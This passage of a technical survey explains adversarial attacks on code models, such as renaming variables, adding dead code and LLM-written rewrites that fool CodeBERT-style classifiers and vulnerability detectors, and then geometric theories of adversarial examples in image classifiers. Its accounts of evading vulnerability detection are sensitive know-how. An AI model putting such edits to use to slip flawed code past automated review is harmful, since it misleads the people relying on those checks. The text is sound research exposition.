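where $e_i$ is the embedding of name $i$ and $\nabla_e J$ is the list of slopes at the embedding now in use. In the example, `array` scores $2(0.5) - 1(0.2) = 0.8$, `temp` scores −0.4 and `ttypes` scores −3. Replacing `array` with `ttypes` should therefore lower the loss by 3.8, compared with 1.2 for `temp`, so the attacker tries `ttypes` first.

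These figures are estimates because the calculation treats the slopes as constant from one name to the other, and that jump can be much longer than a PGD step of a few brightness levels.

### The DAMP search

A targeted attack on a program $c$, with $y_{bad}$ as the wanted wrong answer, goes as follows:

1. Choose one local variable and represent it as a one-hot vector $\bar v$.
2. Hold the weights still and compute the gradient of the loss for $y_{bad}$ with respect to $\bar v$.
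3. Move against the gradient, $v' = \bar v - \eta \, \nabla_{\bar v} J(\theta, c, y_{bad})$, and take the name with the largest entry in the result.
4. Check that the program doesn't already use this name, then rename the variable everywhere.
5. Run the model. If it outputs $y_{bad}$, stop. Otherwise, compute the gradient again at the new name and repeat.

For an untargeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the right answer and changes the minus sign to a plus.

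The attacker can keep several of the best names at each step, rather than just one, and explore from each of them, which makes the procedure a breadth-first search. Yefet and colleagues used a width of 2 and a depth of 2 against code2vec, the first model they attacked. The search tries the two best names, then the two best names found from each of those, so it tries at most six candidates in total. A search takes at most a few seconds.

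To add dead code, the attacker declares an unused variable with a random name at the end of the method, then searches for a better name in the same way. Yefet and colleagues left out edits such as swapping two statements because these have no gradient to follow. They also allowed only one renamed variable or one added declaration per program, which limits the size of the change much as a pixel budget does for images. A single new name is not guaranteed to produce the answer the attacker wants, but it often did, which they found intriguing.

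### One sorting method, five predicted names

Code2vec, published in 2019, predicts the name of a Java method from its body. It represents the method as a set of paths through its syntax tree and chooses from about 200,000 possible names. One of the test methods goes through an array of whole numbers and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left. Code2vec correctly names it `sort`. The table shows the model's prediction after each of four edits, none of which affects how the method sorts.

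| Edit | Predicted name | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | `sort` | 98.54% |
| Rename `array` to `ttypes` | `contains` | 99.97% |
| Rename `array` to `mstyleids` | `get` | 99.99% |
| Rename `array` to `possiblematches` | `indexOf` | 86.99% |
| Add the unused variable `upperhexdigits` | `escape` | 100% |

Yefet and colleagues chose the wrong answers arbitrarily before they searched for names that would produce them. In three of the four cases, the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than it had originally given the right one. The variable `array` occurs nine times in the method, so renaming it changes the model's input in nine places. Declaring `upperhexdigits` only adds one short line to the method.

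### A wrong variable that still compiles

Yefet and colleagues also attacked models that choose which variable belongs in a blank in a C# program. A wrong choice creates a bug, which is usually more serious than a wrong method name. For each blank, the model chooses among two to five variables of the right type. These models are graph neural networks, which treat a program as a graph and pass information along the links between its nodes.

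In one example, the blank is in a method called `Equals`, and a gated graph neural network (GGNN) correctly fills it with the field `DestinationType`. The attacker then renames a local variable in a different method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and the GGNN fills the blank in `Equals` with `SourceType` instead. Both fields have the same type, so the program still compiles, but `Equals` contains a bug.

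The new name is gibberish because these networks build each name from its characters. DAMP therefore computes a slope for every possible character in the name and can produce any combination of letters. In these tests, the attacker always renamed a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

### How often DAMP works

The next table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that stayed correct under untargeted attacks. The last row is for GNN-FiLM, a newer graph network. For comparison, Yefet and colleagues also tried random names, or random characters for the graph networks, with the same number of attempts.

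| Model | Edit | Random choice | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Rename a variable | 34.1% | 6.0% |
| code2vec | Add an unused variable | 54.9% | about 22% |
| GGNN | Rename a variable | 96.2% | 58.0% |
| GNN-FiLM | Rename a variable | 95.6% | 83.6% |

Renaming variables at random changed about two thirds of code2vec's correct answers, whereas random pixel noise within a small budget does little harm to image classifiers. A random name can be far from the original in embedding space, and renaming repeats the change wherever the variable occurs. Using the gradient to choose names is still much more effective, particularly against the graph networks, which random characters hardly affect.

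Forcing a chosen answer is harder than causing any wrong answer. For ten method names picked at random from the common ones, renaming a variable made code2vec output the wanted name in 17% to 90% of cases, depending on the name, and 39% on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 89% comes from the easiest of the ten, `mergeFrom`. Naming a variable after the wanted answer, or after names with similar embeddings, produced `mergeFrom` only 27% of the time. For four of the ten, counting which variable names appear with which method names in the training data found better variable names than the gradient did.

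Yefet and colleagues suggest three reasons why code2vec is much easier to fool than GGNN and GNN-FiLM. It is a shallow network, while GGNN passes information along its links six times and GNN-FiLM ten times. It has 200,000 possible answers, while the other two have at most five. It also has about 350 million parameters, compared with 1.6 million for GGNN and 11.5 million for GNN-FiLM, which they think makes its loss more irregular and easier to exploit.

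Their experiments can't separate these reasons, because the models differ in all three ways at once, as well as in task and programming language. Size is the weakest of the three, because GNN-FiLM has seven times as many parameters as GGNN but resisted better, even though the attacker was allowed ten steps against it and only three against GGNN. Yefet and colleagues attribute this resistance to GNN-FiLM's messages, which depend on the nodes at both ends of a link, and suggest that the model may rely more on program structure and less on names.

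All three are small, specialized models from 2018 to 2020, so the success rates are of historical interest. Most later attacks target models pre-trained on a large collection of code and then fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular task.

### Renaming at random, with a rule for keeping changes

DAMP needs the model's weights, or those of a similar model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, used only the probabilities that a model outputs. Their attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), takes a random walk through renamed versions of a program. At each step, it picks one of the program's own variable or function names at random, picks a random replacement from the vocabulary, and queries the model. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer before the renaming and $p'$ the probability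 after it, the attack keeps the new name with probability

$$\min\left(1, \; \frac{1 - p'}{1 - p}\right).$$

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%. A name that lowers this to 80% gives a ratio of $0.2/0.1 = 2$, so the attack always keeps it. A name that raises it to 95% gives 0.5, so the attack keeps it half the time. Keeping some names that raise the probability lets the search continue when any one renaming would raise it but two together would make the attack succeed.

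The test programs were C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems, and the models had to identify which problem each program solved. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of the programs against an LSTM, which processes tokens in order. It succeeded on 92.1% against ASTNN, which uses the syntax tree and was then the best model on this task, even though ASTNN was more accurate than the LSTM (98.2% compared with 92.9%).

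Zhang and colleagues also tried a word-replacement attack designed for English text. It changed the LSTM's answer for 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of the altered programs were still valid code, so its real success rate was 10.3%.

### Names that a colleague would accept

Every program that MHM produces is valid, but the names it chooses can be bizarre. In a short C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, it renamed the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) argue that altered code must also keep its meaning for human readers, because people review code before they accept it. They call this the "naturalness requirement" and cite a finding that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects failed review because of bad names or breaches of coding conventions.

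Requiring changes to look natural restricts edits to code roughly as a brightness limit restricts edits to images, but naturalness is much harder to measure. Anyone can check whether a pixel's brightness has changed by more than 8 levels, while people can disagree about whether `queue` is an acceptable name for a buffer.

Yang and colleagues' attack, ALERT, uses a pre-trained model, CodeBERT, to suggest new variable names. CodeBERT, released in 2020, was trained on a large collection of code, partly by predicting hidden tokens. ALERT hides a variable name, piece by piece, and uses CodeBERT to predict what would fit. For each place where the variable occurs, it collects 60 suggestions and keeps the 30 whose embeddings in that context are closest to the original's. For the buffer function, one of these was `queue`, and that change alone altered the attacked model's answer.

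ALERT then decides which variable to rename first. It replaces each occurrence of a variable with a marker for "unknown", records how much the probability of the right answer drops, and adds up the drops. Yang and colleagues compare this sum to a gradient because it shows where a change will have the most effect. Starting with the variable that has the largest sum, ALERT tries all the suggested names and keeps the most harmful one before moving to the next variable.

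If this greedy search fails, a genetic algorithm starts from the best names found so far. It combines sets of renamings, changes them at random and keeps the most harmful sets. When CodeBERT was used to detect vulnerable C functions, the greedy search alone succeeded in 49.4% of cases, and the genetic algorithm raised this to 53.6%. MHM reached 35.7% when limited to the same natural names.

Four programmers rated the altered versions of 100 short C functions, scoring from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. ALERT's names averaged 3.95, and the original MHM's averaged about 2 (the paper gives both 2.18 and 1.86). MHM scored only slightly below ALERT when it used ALERT's list of names, so the improvement comes mostly from the list rather than the search.

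The study is small, and its question combines whether a name looks natural with whether it changes what a reader expects. A name can do both. For example, "queue" can look like a natural name for a buffer, but it leads a reader to expect that items are released in the order they arrived.

Yang and colleagues also attacked GraphCodeBERT, a related model that receives information about how values flow through a program. This information didn't make the model consistently more robust. ALERT's success rate on vulnerable functions was 77.0%, higher than for CodeBERT. On clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, it was 8.0%, compared with 27.8% for CodeBERT.

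### Borrowing from programs with a different answer

A variable can have almost any name, so a search that tests one change at a time may miss names that cause errors. CODA, the attack in Tian, Chen and Jin's *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction* (2023), narrows the choice by using programs for which the model gives a different answer. It finds the model's second most likely answer for the target program and collects training programs for which that answer is correct. It then takes a random sample of them and picks the 64 most similar to the target. Finally, it tries to make the target look more like those 64 programs without changing what the target does.

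In the CODA example, the target is again a method that sorts by swapping neighbours, and the model labels it "sort" at 96.5%. A reference program that checks for palindromes uses `while` loops and the names `t` and `len`. CODA changes the target's `for` loops to `while` loops and renames `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`. The model then labels the sorting method "palindrome" at 90.9%.

CODA has 20 rules for rewriting loops, branches, arithmetic and constants. It applies each rule with a probability based on how common the two forms are in the reference programs. If the reference programs contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, CODA converts each `for` loop in the target program to a `while` loop with 75% probability. After these rewrites, it renames variables, starting with the pairs of names that are most alike, and queries the model after each renaming.

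One of the rules for branches can change what a program does. It turns "if A, do this; otherwise, if B, do that" into two separate tests, the second of which checks whether A is false and B is true. If the first action makes A false, the rewritten program may carry out both actions, while the original never does.

The table gives the attack success rates that Tian and colleagues measured on CodeBERT, along with the model's accuracy before the attack. CARROT, an earlier attack, uses gradients to choose new names and dead code.

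| Task | Accuracy | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot vulnerable functions | 63.8% | 33.7% | 53.6% | 89.6% |
| Detect clones | 97.0% | 20.8% | 27.8% | 44.7% |
| Identify the author | 90.4% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 79.1% |
| Identify the problem solved | 98.2% | 44.2% | 10.0% | 56.7% |
| Predict the type of defect | 84.4% | 71.6% | 65.2% | 95.2% |

CODA did best on every task, even though CARROT could use the model's gradients. It was also the fastest, taking 40 hours to attack CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on all five tasks, compared with 159 for CARROT and 199 for ALERT. Four raters scored the naturalness of CODA's and ALERT's results at about 4.5 out of 5, and CARROT's at 2.9. However, CODA takes its reference programs from the model's own training set, which an outsider may not have.

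ALERT and CODA succeeded most often on the two tasks where CodeBERT was least accurate. When a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 64% of the time, it may have only slightly favored many of its correct answers, so a small change to the input can reverse them. The results for clone detection and for identifying the problem are better evidence that renaming and rewriting can overturn answers a model normally gets right.

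Another way to save queries is to predict which name will work next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, collect variable names from public code and use a separate encoder $E$ to turn each into a list of numbers. When a new name lowers the probability of the right answer more than the previous best name did, the change from one to the other gives a direction in which to continue. The attack averages this direction with earlier ones to get $\Delta$, and searches for the names closest to

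$$E(\text{current best name}) + \Delta.$$

This is similar to following a gradient, except that the attacker estimates the direction from past queries. The method again uses nearest neighbours, but it checks dozens of real names around each predicted point, so it doesn't depend on any single match. A replacement must have a similar encoding to the original name and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters. The attack had a higher success rate than MHM and ALERT on all 18 combinations of model and task, but needed the fewest queries on only eight of them.

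Attacks with full access to the model also continued to appear. Like DAMP, the optimized obfuscations of Srikant and colleagues (2021) require the model's weights and work by renaming identifiers and adding dead code.

### What a successful attack costs

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five black-box attacks on three pre-trained models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. Two of the attacks were MHM and ALERT. A third ranked the variables and tried random names for them, and a fourth chose names with similar embeddings. The fifth rewrote statements instead of renaming variables, for example by adding a log message or swapping two independent lines. The tasks were detecting clones, spotting vulnerable code and summarizing a function in one sentence.

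None of the five attacks did well on success rate, number of queries and quality of the altered code all at once. The attacks that succeeded most often usually needed the most queries, and their results tended to look less natural. Replacement names predicted from the surrounding code, as in ALERT, stayed closest to the original program, followed by names with similar embeddings, and random names gave the worst results. An attacker who has to get past both a query limit and a human reviewer will therefore succeed less often than the highest published rates.

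Du and colleagues also found that renaming a variable does the most harm when it appears in a `for` or `if` statement. They used this in a new attack, BeamAttack, which starts with the most promising kinds of statement and keeps several partly altered programs as candidates while it searches. It succeeded more often than ALERT with fewer queries, while keeping the code natural, so the trade-off is partly due to inefficient searches.

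The models seemed less robust when summarizing code than when classifying it, but attack success on the two tasks is hard to compare. An attack on a summary counts as successful if the BLEU score falls to zero. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a summary shares with one written by a person, so an accurate summary in different words can also score zero.

### Letting a language model write the edits

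*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models via Structural and Identifier Perturbations* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes STRIKE, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite code instead of relying on a fixed list of rules. STRIKE cuts a program into small blocks and sends them to OpenChat-3.5, a freely available model, which writes ten alternatives for each block.

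STRIKE first asks for a few harmless lines that look like a programmer's temporary checks, then for a different form of each loop or branch, and finally for a new order of statements that don't depend on each other. After each request, it discards code that doesn't parse, keeps the five versions most similar to the original block, and tests combinations of them on the target model. If the model's answer still hasn't changed, STRIKE renames variables and functions. It takes the new names from programs very unlike the target program, choosing the names most similar to the old ones.

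Averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, STRIKE succeeded on 35.5% of programs for clone detection, 98.5% for vulnerability detection and 73.5% for code summarization. On CodeGPT, it reached 32.5% for clone detection, compared with 18.2% for CODA, the best of the four earlier attacks. The gap was smaller for vulnerability detection, where STRIKE reached 98.8% and CODA 95.0%.

The clone detection result is the lowest but the most informative, because the models were about 96% accurate on that task before the attack. Before the attacks on the other tasks, they were only about 64% accurate on vulnerability detection, and their summaries were poor, with BLEU scores of about 20 out of 100. A newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, gave the wrong answer after 99.96% of STRIKE's attacks, but that test was also on vulnerability detection, where its initial accuracy was 62%.

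It is also unclear which programs the vulnerability results describe. Duan and colleagues say they used Juliet, a suite of C test programs. However, the number of programs in each part of the data and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% exactly match those Yang and colleagues reported for functions from two C projects, FFmpeg and Qemu. This may be a reporting error, but the two collections are very different.

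A language model may ignore its instructions and change what a program does, so Duan and colleagues checked its changes. Automatic checks of the code passed 98.7% of the added lines and 92.6% of the rewritten loops and branches, and were inconclusive for most of the remaining rewrites. The researchers were also able to compile and run about 88% of the altered Juliet programs. Between 98.4% and 98.8% of these behaved as before, either running normally with the same output or failing in the same way. When the researchers counted only the programs that behaved as before, the success rate was still 96.4% to 97.6%. They didn't run any of the programs for the other two tasks.

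Twelve programmers rated 330 pairs of original and altered programs. They found STRIKE's edits natural and rated them about as similar to the original code as ALERT's and BeamAttack's. They gave CODA lower scores, although the four raters in Tian and colleagues' study had judged it as natural as ALERT. Naturalness ratings from different studies therefore don't rank attacks reliably.

Duan and colleagues also removed parts of STRIKE to see which ones mattered. On CodeBERT, the average success rate over the three tasks was 77.0% for the full attack, 63.0% without any of the language model's edits and 28.9% without renaming. The order was the same for CodeGPT and CodeT5. Most of the attack's success depended on changing names, even though a language model also rewrote the structure of the code.

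## First explanation: every image lies close to a wrong class

Carlini and Wagner found a misclassified image within one to three brightness levels, on average, of every ImageNet photograph they tried. A photograph is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each class. One explanation is that, with thousands of dimensions, a classifier can be right about nearly every real photograph while some wrong class's region lies very close to each one.

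### Many small changes that add up

The version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* needs only a linear score, $w \cdot x$. Take a photograph with 150,528 values, give every weight a size of 0.01, and let an attacker change each value by 8/255. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 47.$$

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

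$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.12.$$

Each pixel value changes by the same amount in both cases, but the aligned changes move the score 388 times as far. The ratio is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values. This difference helps explain why training a network on noisy digits hardly protected it in an experiment from the same paper. When attacked with the sign method, the network still misclassified 86% or 90% of digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89% without noisy training.

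Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear. Designers choose components that behave linearly over much of their range, because such networks are easier to train.

Whether a shift of 47 matters depends on the score before the attack. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original score is also a sum over all the pixels, so it can grow just as fast with the number of dimensions. Suppose the example's pixel values are all about 0.5. If the weights match the picture's pattern perfectly, the score is about 750, and a shift of 47 makes little difference. If the weights have no relation to the picture, the score is typically about 2, and the shift is far larger than the score. For small changes to change the classification, the score must be far smaller than the norm of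 the weights, according to the 2024 textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*.

Tanay and Griffin tested their objection by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of dimensions by 51. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, both changes come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions gave the attacker no advantage.

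They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier does not use the left half, so an attacker can change its output only by turning the right half grey and then the other colour, which a person would also notice.

A second challenge to the linear explanation is that many deep networks are exactly linear only within small regions of the input space, and the slopes change from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that pictures and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that networks behave less linearly in the direction of the sign method than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong because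 slopes can change between regions and still point in roughly the same direction. The success of one-step attacks suggests that they often do, although attacks with many steps work better.

### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In a simple example, two classes lie side by side in a thin horizontal strip, with an upright boundary between them. The boundary can tilt a long way and still cross the strip at almost the same place, so the classifier gives nearly every picture the same label as before. But the tilt brings the pictures much closer to the boundary, and a small step out of the strip is then enough to cross it.

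In one calculation, the variance across the strip is one millionth of the variance along it. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers. But the same tilt reduces the distance from a typical picture to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16 of its value when the boundary is upright, because that distance shrinks with the cosine of the angle.

The same effect appeared in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With a strong penalty on large weights, the learned boundary was about 4 degrees from the boundary halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. With a weak penalty, the angle was about 83 degrees. The weak penalty also produced adversarial changes that were faint and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

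Tanay and Griffin therefore suggest that adversarial examples in deep networks come from overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. But ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure how close the boundary is. After one standard rescaling of the pixels, their linear classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, yet changes of about $10^{-18}$ could alter its answers. This case was so extreme because of rounding errors. Tanay and Griffin also say they don't know how to prevent the effect in deep networks, so the link to overfitting remains a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

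*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) extends the idea to data on curved surfaces. If the pictures occupy a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, $D - d$ directions lead off it. For CIFAR-10 pictures, whose surface has about 20 dimensions, there are more than 3,000 such directions, and the training data give almost no information about where the boundary should go in them.

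### Rare errors close to every point

Adversarial examples can also lie among the legitimate data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points.

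They then ran PGD along the surface of the inner sphere, so every altered point still belonged to its class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in the fully trained networks below 100 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors this close are unavoidable for any classifier that makes even a few mistakes on the sphere. If $p$ is its accuracy and $n$ the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

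$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this gives $2.33/22.4 \approx 0.10$. To double the distance, the classifier would have to reduce its errors from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

This is because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. An error region that covers 1% of the surface stays furthest from other points if it forms a cap around one pole, but even that cap reaches almost to the equator, so nearly all points are close to it. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and their errors lay nearly as far from other points as the theorem allows. For this problem, explaining adversarial examples therefore means explaining why the networks make any errors at all.

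With unlimited training data, a simpler network whose form suited the task learned a perfect boundary between the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method gives a nearly perfect, robust classifier for them from a modest amount of data.

Errors can also lie farther from real images than from points on the sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of digits but lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

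### When adversarial examples are inevitable

A more general theorem comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* It covers any classifier and any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space of possible pictures. A random picture from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$, with probability at least

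$$1 - U_c \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

$U_c$ measures how tightly the pictures of the class cluster. It is their highest density relative to an even spread over all possible pictures. If they were spread evenly, $U_c$ would be 1, and 99.97% of them would have an error within a distance of 1. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 is about two thirds of a brightness level per value.

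Real classes cluster far more tightly. If each value in a CIFAR-10 class could use only half the brightness range, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until $\epsilon$ reached about 18, or 85 brightness levels per value, a change anyone could see. Nobody knows $U_c$ for real photographs, so we can't tell whether the theorem implies that small adversarial examples are unavoidable for them.

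The theorem also guarantees nothing at the usual L-infinity budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, because its lower bound on the probability is negative even for evenly spread images. A tighter version helps when a class takes up only a small part of the space, which must be true of at least one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Shafahi and colleagues also argue that a large number of dimensions isn't enough to make images vulnerable. They prove that replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions, leaves the best possible classifier equally hard to fool if the L2 budget grows with the width of the image. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers for MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the two kinds of image have almost the same number of dimensions. They attribute the difference to the greater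 variety of CIFAR-10 images, which lowers $U_c$.

### Class regions full of noise

Salvatore and colleagues changed the question in March 2026 from the dimensions of the space or the data to those of the model's own class regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that it confidently assigns to that class:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

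To sample from this set, they start with a noise picture, in which every value is a random number between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the picture in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class, keeping all values between 0 and 1, and stop once the probability passes 90%. The procedure resembles a targeted PGD attack on a noise picture, but without a budget.

They estimate the dimension of the set from up to a million such samples, in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

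$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a line, but only 3.5% further away in 20 dimensions, so the ratio gives an estimate of the dimension. This estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the figures for networks are lower bounds.

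The table gives the participation ratios. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with captions, and its test on large pictures used photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

| Model | Dimensions of the input | Natural pictures of a class | Model's set for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
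| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small pictures | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| CLIP, scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| CLIP, a meaningless caption | 150,528 | none exist | over 135,000 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

Natural CIFAR-10 pictures have about 20 dimensions, as estimated from the distances between neighbouring pictures. The sets of pictures that the standard network confidently assigns to each class have at least 500, and those of the most robust networks have about 150. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" between machine and human perception. The standard network confidently labels as "cat" a vast number of pictures that look like static to a person.

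CLIP gives similarity scores rather than class probabilities, so the researchers counted a picture as a match if it scored at least 0.6. Real pictures score only about 0.3 for a simple caption, and noise scores about 0.25. The researchers used gradient ascent to make noise pictures that scored 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom" and others that scored 0.6 for "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The two sets had practically the same dimension, so the measure doesn't depend on whether the caption means anything.

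### From dimension to distance

To explain why a high dimension should bring errors closer, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a filled ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions, placed at random among the possible pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left(0, \; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and there are $D - d$ such directions. For CIFAR-10, this term falls from about 509 at $d = 20$ to 2 at $d = 3{,}060$.

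The second term depends on the radii, so dimension alone doesn't determine the distance. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 0.01 has a first term of zero and a second term of almost 512, the expected squared distance between two random pictures. Salvatore and colleagues report that with radii drawn from 6 to 30, the total falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions, but their formula gives about 13 for such radii at $d = 3{,}060$.

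Both totals are too large to explain real attacks. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3, and Carlini and Wagner's average L2 change of 0.33 gives a squared distance of 0.11. The ellipsoid shows how a larger set can come closer to a random picture, but it doesn't predict how close a trained network's errors will be.

### The trend across 18 networks

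Salvatore and colleagues therefore tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and those sets were further from random noise. The squared distance from the noise was near zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. The same trends appeared among ImageNet networks.

The samples changed too. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios for different classes ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and every sample looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some of their samples were recognizable animals. This change in the samples is the most persuasive evidence, because a person can see that the sets have moved closer to human concepts. But even in the most robust networks,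 the main directions of variation agreed with those of natural pictures only slightly better than chance.

The trend is a correlation, and robustness may cause the low dimension rather than result from it. A robust network won't classify a noise image as a cat after a small change, so each sample has to be changed more and gains more structure in the process. Training on adversarial examples may also cause both the robustness and the low dimension. None of the networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension of its sets. Training one to do so and then measuring its robust accuracy would be a much better test of whether robustness requires low-dimensional sets.

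Starting from noise also makes the high dimension hard to interpret. Strictly speaking, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network whose probabilities change continuously, because a small enough change in any direction won't bring a probability that is above 90% down to 90%. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, and noise already spreads almost evenly in every direction. If a tiny change to noise is enough for a standard network to classify it as a cat, the network's cat samples will have nearly the same participation ratio as the noise. The high dimension and the short distance from noise are then largely the same finding.

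The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Standard networks often give at least 95% confidence to CIFAR-10 pictures that they classify correctly, but robust networks give only 60% to 70%. A picture therefore has to be an unusually clear example to reach 90% on a robust network, while an ordinary one can reach it on a standard network.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance test for the truck class, starting from real photographs of other classes. These distances were slightly shorter than the distances from noise, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This suggests that the distance trend holds for real photographs, but it doesn't settle what the dimension estimates mean.

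### From pixels to tokens

Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any given token, exponentially many nonsense sequences would lead a language model to predict that token next with high probability. They haven't measured this, and they don't discuss code models.

Even if the claim is right, nonsense sequences are of little use to an attacker who must keep a program working. The attacker needs a program that computes the same thing as the original but gets a wrong answer from the model, and we can't tell from the size of the model's full set how many such programs it contains. The sampling method, which relies on small steps, also doesn't transfer easily to tokens.

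A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues is closer to the case of token edits, because it limits how many values an attacker can change but not how much each one changes. If the images in a class were spread evenly over all possible images with 3,072 values, changing 128 values would be enough to cause an error on at least 99% of the images in that class. Photographs are not spread evenly, and code is even further from meeting this assumption, because valid programs are a tiny, scattered fraction of all token sequences.

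The linear argument partly applies to code models, because the effects of renaming a variable can add up across every place it occurs. By the same argument, random changes should do little harm. This was true of the two graph networks that Yefet and colleagues tested but not of code2vec, so code2vec's errors don't require the careful alignment that makes pixel attacks work.

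## Second explanation: models use real regularities that people ignore

Geometry helps explain why a wrong class lies close to every picture, but it doesn't explain what an attack changes. The pattern that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon looks like static to a person. It could be an accident of one network's weights, or a faint trace of something that real gibbon photographs share and people don't notice.

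Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns people ignore are often real evidence of the correct label. Training rewards a classifier only for right answers, so the classifier will use any signal that predicts the label. Training doesn't favor features such as ears or tails, and some of the other signals are so faint that a change within the permitted size can reverse them.

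### Useful, robust and non-robust features

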